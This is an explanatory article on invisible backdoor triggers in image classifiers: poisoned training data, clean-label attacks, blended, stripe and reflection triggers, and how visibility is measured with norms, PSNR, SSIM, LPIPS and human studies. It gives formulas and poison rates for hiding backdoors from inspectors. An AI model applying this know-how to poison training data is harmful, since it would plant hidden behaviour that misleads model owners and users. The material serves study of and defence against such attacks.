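# Invisible backdoor triggers in image models: reflections, small-norm noise, coloured contours and hidden strings

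## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean for one to be invisible?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "stop sign". A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training and that appears only when a picture carries a particular change, called the trigger. The network performs as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but it returns the target label, which the attacker chose in advance, for any picture with the trigger, whatever the picture shows. The first papers on backdoors in neural networks came out in 2017, and much of the work since then has been on triggers that people would not notice. Researchers call these triggers invisible, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

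### How poisoned images teach a trigger

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The simplest attack adds some false examples to that set. The attacker takes pictures from various classes, pastes the same small patch onto each, and gives them all the target label, say "bird". The training set now contains thousands of trucks with the label "truck" and a handful with the patch and the label "bird". Only the patch reliably distinguishes the two groups, so the network learns to treat it as strong evidence for "bird". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective as a sum of two errors, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. A large network can usually make both small at once.

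In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran a patch attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The poison rate, which is the share of training images that carry the trigger, was 0.3%, or 150 images. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on test images without a trigger, was 94.7%, the same as for that network without poisoning. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label, was 100%. Papers normally leave out test images that already belong to the target class, which in CIFAR-10 leaves 9,000, so the patch redirected practically all of those.

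The matching clean accuracies make the backdoor hard for a defender to detect, because the usual check is to test the model on held-out pictures, which do not carry the trigger. The attack does not always work this well. Tajalli and colleagues used the same patch attack at the same poison rate on Imagenette, a much smaller set of larger photographs, and got a success rate of 86.7%.

### What the attacker controls

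In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed a powerful attacker who trains the model. The victim either hires an outside firm to do the training or downloads a ready-made network and adapts it. The attacker can alter the training data, change the training procedure or set the weights by hand. The victim sees none of this and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on a private test set.

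In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who slips some pictures into somebody else's training set, for instance as an insider on a data collection team, and knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the data. In one of their face recognition experiments, 115 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate of 97.43%. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

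If an attacker only supplies data, the person who trains the model can inspect the poisoned images, so the poisoning must escape their notice. But if the attacker trains the model, the victim never sees the training set, and the poisoned images in it don't need to be disguised. Guo and colleagues therefore require poisoned images to resemble clean ones only in the first case.

Even when a trigger is too faint to see, a wrong label can make a poisoned image look suspicious, as when a truck is labelled "bird". The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) notes this weakness in several invisible attacks. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily such images can be found. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean ones, and used it to rank the 50,000 by how badly each label fitted its picture. The 300 worst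 fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled.

A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. To plant a backdoor for "bird", the attacker adds the trigger to photographs of birds. But the network can recognise these as birds without the trigger, so it tends not to learn the trigger. When Turner and colleagues restricted the ordinary patch attack to correctly labelled images, it mostly failed: even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. They then distorted the poisoned photographs slightly, so that the birds were harder to recognise and the trigger was more useful for classification.

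Poison rates for clean-label attacks can be misleading because papers often give them as a percentage of the target class. In a dataset with ten classes of equal size, poisoning 30% of one class means poisoning 3% of the training set.

### From a sticker to faint stripes

The triggers in *BadNets* were easy to see. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. On American traffic signs, they used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each of these, the backdoored network classified more than 90% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

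Chen and colleagues were the first to treat visibility as something to reduce. Their blended trigger mixes a second image into the whole picture. If x is the original picture, k the pattern and α a number between 0 and 1, the result is

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

so that a small α leaves the pattern faint. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise. At α = 0.2 the cartoon shows through like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. The same amount of blending can therefore be obvious or nearly undetectable to a person, depending on the pattern.

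Two years later Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, combined a faint pattern with correct labels. For traffic signs they added a wave of brightness across the width of the picture:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here i is the row, j the column, m the number of columns, f the number of waves and Δ their height. With f = 6 and Δ = 20, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the sign gets six soft vertical stripes, which Barni and colleagues described as almost invisible. For handwritten digits they used a ramp that brightens slowly from left to right, which disappears against the dark, even background. The ramp did not suit traffic signs because the network could hardly detect it among all the texture, so a pattern that is hard for people to see may also be hard for the network to detect.

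Because the labels were left correct, the attack needed a large share of altered images to work well. When 20% of the training images of the digit 4 carried the ramp, the model classified only 23% of other digits as 4s when they received the same ramp at test time. This rose to 67% when 30% of the training 4s carried the ramp.

The sticker, the cartoon and the stripes are all fixed triggers, meaning every poisoned picture receives the same pattern. An input-dependent trigger's pixel pattern differs from picture to picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, define a strict version in which no two different images carry the same trigger. They argue that defences of the time worked largely because triggers were fixed, so a defender could look for whatever the poisoned images had in common.

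Later designs went further in hiding the pattern, and four kinds stand out:

- A reflection trigger lays a faint second photograph over the picture, as a window pane does, an idea from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*.
- A small-norm noise trigger adds a speckle that an optimiser shapes under a penalty on its overall size, one of two methods from Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*.
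- A coloured-contour trigger tints the outlines of whatever the picture already shows.
- A hidden-string trigger uses a neural network to encode a short piece of text in the picture as noise, which is how Li, Li and colleagues produced a different trigger for every image.

Reflections fit somewhat loosely into the division between fixed and input-dependent triggers. They vary from one picture to the next, but the attacker draws them at random from a stock of photographs rather than basing them on the picture.

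### Three meanings of "invisible"

Most papers call a trigger invisible when the change it makes is too small to see. Ideally, nobody could tell the poisoned image from its clean version. Noise, tinted contours and hidden strings all aim at this. *WaNet* (2021) does too, but it bends the picture very slightly instead of adding anything to it, relying on how poorly people perceive smooth distortions of shape.

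Reflection triggers are invisible in a different sense, because a viewer may see the reflection but assume that somebody took the photograph through glass. Liu and colleagues use many different reflections to keep that assumption plausible, since real ones vary from scene to scene. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) goes further and uses whole objects as triggers, such as a harness, in pictures where the object would not seem out of place. "Inconspicuous" would be a better word than "invisible" for all of these. Even the Post-it could count as inconspicuous, since people do stick things on road signs.

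Finally, a trigger can be invisible only during training. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) kept the trigger out of the training images and used a plainly visible patch at test time. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify pictures of class A as class B when they have the patch. The attacker takes a genuine picture of B and changes each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that its features (the intermediate numbers the network uses to decide) are nearly the same as those of a picture of A with the patch. The changed picture still looks like B to a person, and its label is correct. However, the network learns to associate those features with B. At test time, adding the patch to a picture of A produces those features, so the network classifies it as B.

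The patch in Saha and colleagues' main experiments covered less than 2% of the image. It cut the network's accuracy on unseen pictures from 98% to 40% in a two-class task. They argued that a visible patch is practical because pasting it onto an image is easier than altering many pixels. In their attack, the victim only adapts a pre-trained network. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) extended hidden triggers to networks that the victim trains from scratch.

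In a common, milder form of the same idea, the attacker uses one pattern throughout but makes it faint in the training images and stronger at test time. In the face recognition experiment with 115 poisoned images, Chen and colleagues blended the noise at α = 0.2 during training. The success rate was 53.74% with the same strength at test time and 97.43% with α = 0.5. When 30% of the 4s carried Barni and colleagues' ramp, doubling its strength at test time raised the success rate from 67% to 86%. A paper can therefore truthfully report both an invisible trigger and a high success rate, even if the trigger was invisible only in the training images and the success rate was measured with a stronger one.

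### Who is looking, and at what

Whether a trigger counts as invisible depends on the viewer. Someone checking a training set sees thousands of labelled pictures and has no originals to compare them with, unless the attacker tampered with a well-known collection. They may notice a wrong label more readily than the trigger. Someone watching a system in use sees pictures one at a time, without labels. In their 2019 paper, Li and colleagues consider this second kind of viewer, an administrator who might become suspicious of an odd input. Sometimes nobody looks at the inputs to a system in use, and the attacker can then make the trigger in them as bold as necessary, as Turner and colleagues point out.

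The strictest test of invisibility is to compare the poisoned image with its clean original. The usual similarity scores do this by measuring how much the two differ. A researcher can make this comparison, but a victim rarely can. It also suits some triggers badly. A reflection changes many pixels but may not bother anyone, so a poor score is weak evidence that a person would find the image suspicious.

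Studies with human viewers vary just as much in the tasks they set. In the *WaNet* study, participants learned how the attack worked and then tried to tell 25 traffic-sign pictures from their 25 backdoored copies. They were wrong 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people saw groups of five pictures and tried to find the one poisoned picture in each. They failed about 80% of the time, the same rate as guessing. Both papers call their figure a success fooling rate, but the two figures aren't comparable because the tasks differ. In the harness study, 40 people had to tell poisoned pictures from genuine photographs that also contained a harness. That test is sensible for an object trigger but would be meaningless for noise.

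Whether an attack counts as invisible can depend on whether researchers measure it in the training images or the test images. Tajalli and colleagues measured Narcissus, a clean-label attack, at both stages on CIFAR-10. It changed each pixel by at most about 6% of the full brightness range in the training images and about 19% in the test images.

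## How is the visibility of a trigger measured?

Researchers either compute a similarity score between the clean and poisoned images or show images to people and count how often they spot the poisoned one. Scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but each ignores some aspects of visibility, and two scores can rank the same pair of triggers in opposite orders.

### Adding up the pixel changes

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image, at 32 by 32 pixels, has 3,072 of them. Subtracting the clean image from the poisoned one leaves a list of changes, δ1 to δn, and a norm reduces that list to one number:

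- L_0 = the number of pixels that changed
- L_1 = |δ1| + |δ2| + … + |δn|
- L_2 = √(δ1² + δ2² + … + δn²)
- L_infinity = the largest |δi|

The L_0 norm counts the changed pixels without measuring how much each one changed, and L_infinity measures only the largest change, regardless of how many pixels changed. L_1 and L_2 depend on both the number and size of the changes, but not on their position. The same ten pixel changes therefore give the same value whether they form a straight line or are scattered across a lawn, although the line is easier to see.

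The mean squared error (MSE) is L_2 squared and divided by n. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts it on a logarithmic scale. *DSBA* (2026), a recent backdoor paper, gives the usual formula:

PSNR = 10 log10(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, here 255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change: an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is a tenth as large, and an increase of 3 decibels means it is about half as large. Since PSNR is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, it also doesn't depend on where in the image the changes are.

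Adding 1 to every value in a 32 by 32 image makes a change far too faint to see, while turning a single black pixel white leaves a visible dot.

| Change | L_0 (pixels) | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 1 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 765 | 441.7 | 255 | 63.5 | 30.1 dB |

The white dot is the smaller change under L_0 and L_1 but the larger one under every other measure. Tajalli and colleagues saw a similar split among real attacks, where a small patch can score well on L_1 and L_2 but badly on L_infinity because it changes a few pixels a lot.

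Changing every value by 8 would also give a PSNR of 30.1 dB, so the same score can come from one bright dot or from faint noise all over the image. PSNR also depends on image size. The same white dot scores 47.0 dB on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, because the error is averaged over 49 times as many pixels. Tajalli and colleagues noticed this effect with an attack whose trigger has a fixed size, and they recommend that papers state the image resolution with the score.

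The formula can also be used to check published figures. Computers store each colour value as eight binary digits, or bits, and the lowest bit is worth 1. In their 2019 paper, Li and colleagues hide a text trigger by overwriting these lowest bits with the bits of the text, which changes a colour value by 1 wherever the old and new bits differ. In a typical photograph, about half the lowest bits are zeros and half are ones, so overwriting them all flips about half of them, whatever the text. Flipping half of them gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and a PSNR of 51.14 dB at any image size.

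*Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the coloured-contour trigger, reports for comparison that this lowest-bit trigger scored 51.14 dB on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and 51.13 dB on CIFAR-10. The match suggests that the text in the test filled the lowest bit of every value without spilling into the second-lowest bit, which would have lowered the score.

### Pixel scales

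The same change to an image has a different norm on different pixel scales, so the reader needs to know the scale to interpret the norm. Many programs divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An L_infinity of 8 then becomes 8/255, or 0.031, and an L_2 of 55.4 becomes 0.217. Some programs also normalise the image by subtracting the dataset's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, the L_infinity of 0.031 becomes 0.125.

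Li and colleagues report noise triggers with an L_2 of 10 and others with an L_infinity of 0.1, but it is unclear what scale of pixel values these refer to. They confine the noise to values between 0 and 255, but on that scale, rounding the image to whole numbers would erase a change of 0.1. An L_2 of 10 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.18. This is less than one step on the 0–255 scale, but on the 0–1 scale it is equivalent to 46 of those steps, which is heavy noise.

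PSNR avoids the problem as long as MAX matches the pixel scale. Computing the error on images that run from 0 to 1 but leaving MAX at 255 inflates PSNR by 48.1 dB, enough to make almost any trigger look invisible.

### SSIM and PASS

SSIM, or structural similarity, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. In the version that Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, use, each window is 11 by 11 pixels, with most weight at its centre. The score for a window is the product of three terms:

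luminance = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

contrast = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

structure = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

For the windows x and y, μ is the average brightness and σ is the standard deviation. The covariance σxy is high when both windows brighten and darken in the same places. The constants prevent division by zero. Li and colleagues set C1 to about 6.5, C2 to about 58.5 and C3 to half of C2, on the 0–255 scale. The SSIM of the image is the average over all windows. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the images are identical.

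Unlike PSNR, SSIM takes the surroundings of a change into account. Random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by 1 lowers the score to about 0.983 in a window of flat grey, but only to 0.9998 in a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 50. This broadly matches human perception, because texture makes noise harder to see. However, SSIM can exaggerate changes in dark areas. Raising a pure black area from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0.867, though nobody could see the difference.

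The SSIM formula also needs a single brightness value for each pixel, so programs often convert the image to grey first, as *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) does. This conversion can hide colour changes. For example, if grey is calculated with the common mix of 21% red, 72% green and 7% blue, adding 10 to a pixel's red value and subtracting 3 from its green value leaves the grey value almost unchanged. SSIM can therefore understate how visible a tint used as a trigger is.

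Small movements cause the opposite problem. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many values, especially along edges, and so gives poor scores, but people hardly notice. Rozsa and colleagues proposed PASS, the perceptual adversarial similarity score, to deal with this. A program first finds the shift, rotation, stretch or tilt that best lines up the altered image x′ with the original x, and only then computes SSIM:

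PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(ψ(x′, x), x)

Here ψ is the alignment, which treats the whole picture as one flat sheet and so cannot undo local bends like those in *WaNet*. Li and colleagues use PASS for their hidden-text and added-noise triggers. Neither trigger moves anything in the picture, so PASS should give nearly the same score as SSIM.

### LPIPS

LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. A program feeds both images to a neural network that already knows how to classify pictures and reads off the features, the network's intermediate numbers, at several layers. It then computes

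d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l,hw − y′_l,hw)‖²

Each layer l has a grid of H_l by W_l positions, and y_l,hw is the list of features at one position, scaled to length 1. At each position, the program subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight from w_l, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers. In the usual version, the network stays fixed and only the weights are fitted to human judgements. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images are less similar.

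LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them. In *Poison Ink*, Zhang and colleagues used AlexNet, which *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes as common practice. Li and colleagues say they used VGG, so the two sets of values are not directly comparable.

A particular LPIPS value is also hard to picture. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), saving an image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006, trimming two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, and adding noise of up to 8/255 gave 0.067. The noise was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025) reports 0.09 for noise of the same maximum size in a different set of images, and 0.24 for noise of up to twice that size. It argues that a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is low, and that calling a change imperceptible takes more evidence.

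All of these scores require the clean original, but *BackdoorBench* (2024) includes two that don't. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the poisoned images as a group with clean images of the target class, and BRISQUE rates the quality of a single image without a reference.

### Asking people

In a forced-choice study, participants see a clean image and its poisoned copy and must pick one. For *Poison Ink*, Zhang and colleagues took 50 clean images and made a poisoned copy of each with every attack. They asked 30 volunteers, all familiar with backdoor attacks, which image in each pair was clean. That gave 1,500 answers per attack. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, so guessing gives 50%. With 1,500 independent answers, chance would move the rate by about 2.5 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the answers come from only 30 people.

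If a share d of viewers notice the trigger and the rest guess, the fooling rate, or share of wrong answers, is (1 − d)/2. A fooling rate of 40% therefore means that about 20% of viewers noticed the trigger, and a rate of 25% means that half did. Vision researchers call a difference that gets 75% correct answers one just-noticeable difference, or JND. A fooling rate far above 50% would not be a success for the attacker, since it would mean that people can tell the images apart but mistake which is which.

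Forcing a choice between two images also removes the bias from people's tendency to answer yes or no. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead showed people 50 images one at a time and asked whether each was altered. Someone who always says yes catches every altered image, so the results mean little without the error rate on clean ones. People do report differences that are not there. In one test, Zhang and colleagues, the developers of LPIPS, showed people two patches for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Their figures imply that people called at least 12% of the identical control pairs different.

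Good studies also check that participants are paying attention. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, has each participant rate how modified 106 images look. Six of these are obvious checks, and participants who fail two of them count as inattentive.

*Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the JND changes with screen size, viewing distance and lighting, and describes much more sensitive tests. In one, the original and the altered image alternate in the same spot about eight times a second, and any difference shows up as flicker. A newer method also doubles the size of the image and the strength of the difference. A trigger that passes a side-by-side comparison could easily fail these tests, though hardly anyone would inspect a training set this way.

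### How well the scores match what people see

Much of the evidence on norms comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a model with no backdoor. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people looking at faces did no better than chance when the noise stayed within 4/255. At 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time.

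Those limits may not carry over to other patterns. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with the same L_infinity limit of 16. They flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Participants had to flag exactly 20 images, although all 40 were altered, so the 30% is only a relative result and does not mean that 70% would pass inspection. Still, visibility varied a lot between attacks with the same limit on the largest change.

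The original evidence for LPIPS was a large forced-choice experiment. Zhang and colleagues distorted a small patch of a photograph in two ways and asked people which version was closer to the original. They scored each metric by how many people agreed with its choice. L_2 and SSIM both got about 63%, and three classification networks got 67% to 69% even before any fitting to human judgements. People reached only 73.9%, because they often disagree with each other. The networks were therefore better, but within a possible range of only 50% to about 74%. Many of the distortions, such as blurring and warping, were also ones that L_2 and SSIM handle badly.

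The ranking of the scores changes when the differences between images are faint. Mohammadi and colleagues tested 27 scores on 300 compressed versions of five photographs, whose damage people had already judged in units of just noticeable difference (JND). They report how closely each score's ordering of the images matched people's ordering, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Damage up to 1 JND (115 images) | Damage above 1 JND (185 images) |
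|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.784 | 0.400 |
| LPIPS | 0.814 | 0.612 |
| SSIM | 0.864 | 0.704 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.852 | 0.893 |

ColorVideoVDP is a score built on a model of human vision. In the faint range, which matters most for invisible triggers, SSIM did slightly better than LPIPS, and PSNR did fairly well. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that learned scores do worse in this range because their training data contain few images of such high quality. Ranking images is easier than predicting how visible the damage is, though, and for more than two thirds of the faint images, even the best score missed the human value by more than the uncertainty in the human ratings could explain. The results are only a rough guide to how the scores behave on backdoors, because compression damage differs from a trigger and the test used only five photographs.

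*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the reasons. It tested 34 quality metrics on the kind of striped patterns that vision scientists show to people. On a plain background, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, about two to four per degree of the visual field. PSNR gives the same result for every width, and SSIM reacts most to the finest stripes, which people see less well. Agreement with human sensitivity on this test was 0.062 for SSIM, 0.393 for LPIPS with AlexNet, 0.428 for PSNR and 0.89 for ColorVideoVDP. ColorVideoVDP has an advantage here because the test uses the same model of human sensitivity that it is built on.

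When the stripes lay on top of another pattern, LPIPS with AlexNet did much better, at 0.879, compared with 0.483 for SSIM and 0.446 for PSNR. LPIPS may therefore measure a trigger's visibility more reliably against foliage than against a clear sky.

More recent work suggests that the scores become less dependable as the differences get smaller. In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) compressed 70 images into 9,618 versions, in steps of about a fifth of a just-noticeable difference (JND), and compared 36 scores on them. The scores disagreed substantially, and more so as the steps got finer. The dataset has no human ratings yet, so it can't be used to tell which scores are right.

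## How can a reflection act as a trigger?

Photographs taken through glass often contain a faint reflection of whatever is on the photographer's side. Refool, an attack Liu and colleagues introduced in *Reflection Backdoor*, uses such a reflection as its trigger. A program adds the reflection to existing digital images, both in training and at test time, so the attack needs no real glass.

### The image equation

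The poisoned image is the clean image plus a filtered copy of another photograph:

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the clean image, x_R is the photograph that supplies the reflection, and k is a small grid of weights. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of x_R with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Refool adds the reflection's light to the clean image without dimming it, whereas Chen and colleagues' blended trigger fades the original picture as the pattern grows stronger.

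The choice of k gives three kinds of reflection:

- **In focus.** The reflected scene and the scene behind the glass are equally sharp. In this case k is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4, which dims the second photograph without blurring it.
- **Out of focus.** The camera focuses on the scene behind the glass, so the reflection is soft. The weights in k form a smooth bump that spreads each point of the second photograph over its neighbours.
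- **Double image.** Thick glass reflects from its front and back surfaces. There are two peaks in k, which produce two copies of the reflection, a few pixels apart and unequal in strength.

### Many photographs, one trigger

Liu and colleagues took 5,000 candidate photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday scenes, and ranked them by how often each one made a trial model output the target label when used as a reflection. They kept the top 200. They selected reflections this way because a small reflection may be hard for the network to learn and a strong one is easier for people to notice. However, the ranking counts only successes, so it does not filter out reflections that are too visible.

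Each poisoned training image receives one of the 200 reflections at random, and so does each test image.

It is not obvious why a network should treat 200 different patterns as one trigger. It might memorise them one by one, or it might learn something that reflections have in common. The size of the experiments favours the second explanation. On one set of Chinese traffic signs, Liu and colleagues poisoned 0.91% of 2,028 training images, which is about 18. Those 18 images can have carried at most 18 of the 200 reflections, yet the attack success rate was 91.70% with reflections drawn from the whole pool. Most of the reflections in the test were therefore new to the network. (Liu and colleagues also enlarged the traffic-sign and face datasets with cropped and rotated copies. If they added reflections after making the copies, the network could have seen more of the pool.)

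A theoretical result helps explain why varying the reflection need not weaken the trigger. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved an upper limit on how often a clean-label trigger fails on new images, provided that the trigger meets three conditions. One condition is that the triggers on target-class images follow nearly the same distribution as those on all other images. A fixed trigger meets this condition automatically, and reflections drawn at random from one pool should too, because the choice of reflection doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

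The other two conditions are harder to check for reflections. The trigger must confuse a network trained on clean data, and it must work as a shortcut, a pattern that the network can learn in place of the object itself. In the supplement to *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu and colleagues show three ordinary photographs with reflections that a classifier got wrong, including a black bear labelled a rocking chair with 82% confidence. These are weak evidence that reflections confuse a network trained on clean data, since they come from a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, and the reflections may not have caused the errors.

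### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested Refool on five datasets: three of traffic signs, one of faces and a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used clean-label poisoning throughout, adding reflections to 20% of the target class, or between 0.57% and 3.27% of all training images. They ranked the reflections using only the German traffic sign dataset and reused the same 200 for the other four.

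The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The number of poisoned images follows from the poison rate and the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Poisoned / all training images | BadNets | Turner and colleagues | Barni and colleagues | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German signs) | 151 / 4,772 | 24.12 | 78.03 | 73.26 | 91.67 |
| BelgiumTSC (Belgian signs) | 82 / 3,556 | 11.40 | 46.25 | 51.89 | 85.70 |
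| CTSRD (Chinese signs) | 18 / 2,028 | 25.24 | 63.63 | 57.39 | 91.70 |
| PubFig (faces) | 30 / 5,181 | 42.86 | 78.67 | 69.01 | 81.30 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-34 | 406 / 12,406 | 15.77 | 55.38 | 63.84 | 82.11 |
| ImageNet subset, DenseNet | 406 / 12,406 | 20.14 | 67.43 | 68.00 | 75.16 |

Refool scored highest in every row, but its lead over the next best attack ranged from 34 points on the Belgian signs to under 3 on faces. Its lowest score was with DenseNet, the only network in the table that differs in design from the one used to rank the reflections. The ranking may suit some networks better than others, though a single comparison isn't enough to establish that.

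Clean accuracy in these tests was between 0.2 and 2.1 points lower than an unpoisoned model's. Liu and colleagues describe the loss as less than 3% in all their tests, though their supplement contains two exceptions. When they repeated the attack on the German signs with other target classes, the success rate stayed between 88% and 92%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.40% to 81.75% for one class and to 81.29% for another. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice a loss of six points.

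On the German signs, Liu and colleagues also varied the share of the target class that they poisoned. The success rate rose until that share reached 40% (6.3% of the whole training set), then levelled off.

### Why BadNets scored so low

BadNets redirected more than 90% of stop signs in its original experiments, which used changed labels, but scored only 11% to 43% here, where the labels were correct.

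Turner and colleagues explain that correct labels make the patch less effective because a network's weights change most in response to images it classifies badly. A correctly labelled stop sign with a small patch in the corner is still easy to classify, so it has little influence on the weights. *Narcissus* (2022) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. The success rates of BadNets and the blended trigger were more than 76% lower with correct labels than with changed labels.

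The BadNets patch may have had no effect in two of the tests. Liu and colleagues define attack success as the share of test images that the model assigns to the target class after they add the trigger, and they do not mention excluding images that already belong to that class. If those images count, a trigger with no effect would still score roughly the target class's share of the test set. Judging by the poison rates, the target class made up 11.6% of the Belgian training images and 16.4% of the ImageNet ones, close to BadNets' scores of 11.40% and 15.77% respectively. If those images were counted, excluding them would lower Refool's ImageNet score only slightly, from 82.11% to about 79%.

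The BadNets column is thus evidence that an ordinary patch works poorly for clean-label poisoning, but it provides little evidence on whether reflections make better triggers than patches in general. Turner and colleagues' attack and Barni and colleagues' stripes are fairer comparisons, since both were designed to work with correct labels. Even so, Liu and colleagues ran both with the settings from the original papers, while they selected Refool's reflections for success.

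It is not settled why a reflection succeeds where a patch fails. A reflection covers much of the picture and may make the object harder to recognise, an effect Turner and colleagues achieved through deliberate distortion. Guo and colleagues class Refool as a clean-label attack that relies on a strong, specially designed pattern rather than on weakening the object's features. A reflection could plausibly do some of both.

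### The three kinds of reflection compared

Liu and colleagues tried each kind of reflection alone on the German signs, then a random mixture, which they used in the main tests. The last column below is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE) with the usual PSNR formula and a maximum pixel value of 255.

| Reflection | Attack success | Clean accuracy | SSIM | MSE | Reported PSNR | PSNR implied by MSE |
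|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In focus | 87.30% | 83.59% | 0.883 | 62.11 | 26.68 dB | 30.20 dB |
| Out of focus | 90.46% | 85.00% | 0.896 | 60.54 | 27.45 dB | 30.31 dB |
| Double image | 90.33% | 85.63% | 0.786 | 95.87 | 23.01 dB | 28.31 dB |
| Mixture | 91.67% | 86.30% | 0.828 | 73.44 | 24.98 dB | 29.47 dB |

The out-of-focus reflection changed the images least by all three similarity scores and still worked about as well as the double image. Blurring removes the second photograph's sharp edges, while the double image adds each edge twice. The mixture's attack success was only 1.2 points higher than the out-of-focus reflection's, and its SSIM was clearly worse.

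Such small gaps in success may not be real. Liu and colleagues note on their code page that results vary a little with the network's starting point and the optimisation method, and they leave this instability to future work. The in-focus reflection does look somewhat weaker than the other three, whose order could easily change in another run.

### Is the change as small as the figures suggest?

Liu and colleagues argue that Refool is stealthier than its competitors partly because it changes the pixels less. They measured the average change over 500 images of Chinese traffic signs:

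| Attack | L_2 | L_1 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 145.15 | 119.65 | 273.73 |
| Barni and colleagues | 147.13 | 125.50 | 201.55 |
| Refool | 113.67 | 72.06 | 75.30 |

The L_1 and L_2 columns in the table can't be ordinary vector norms, because L_1 is smaller than L_2 for all three attacks. The square of an ordinary L_1 norm equals the square of the L_2 norm plus twice the sum of the products of the sizes of each pair of changes. None of those products is negative, so L_1 is never smaller than L_2. The same is true of averages over many images.

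Barni and colleagues' stripes also provide a check on the sizes, because their formula gives the exact change. A wave of height 20 has a mean squared error of 20²/2, or 200, which is close to the table's 201.55, so the MSE column seems to use the standard scale. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the stripes should have an L_2 of about 5,490 and an L_1 of about 1.9 million. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the norms would be about 21.5 and 7,500. Neither pair is close to 147.13 and 125.50.

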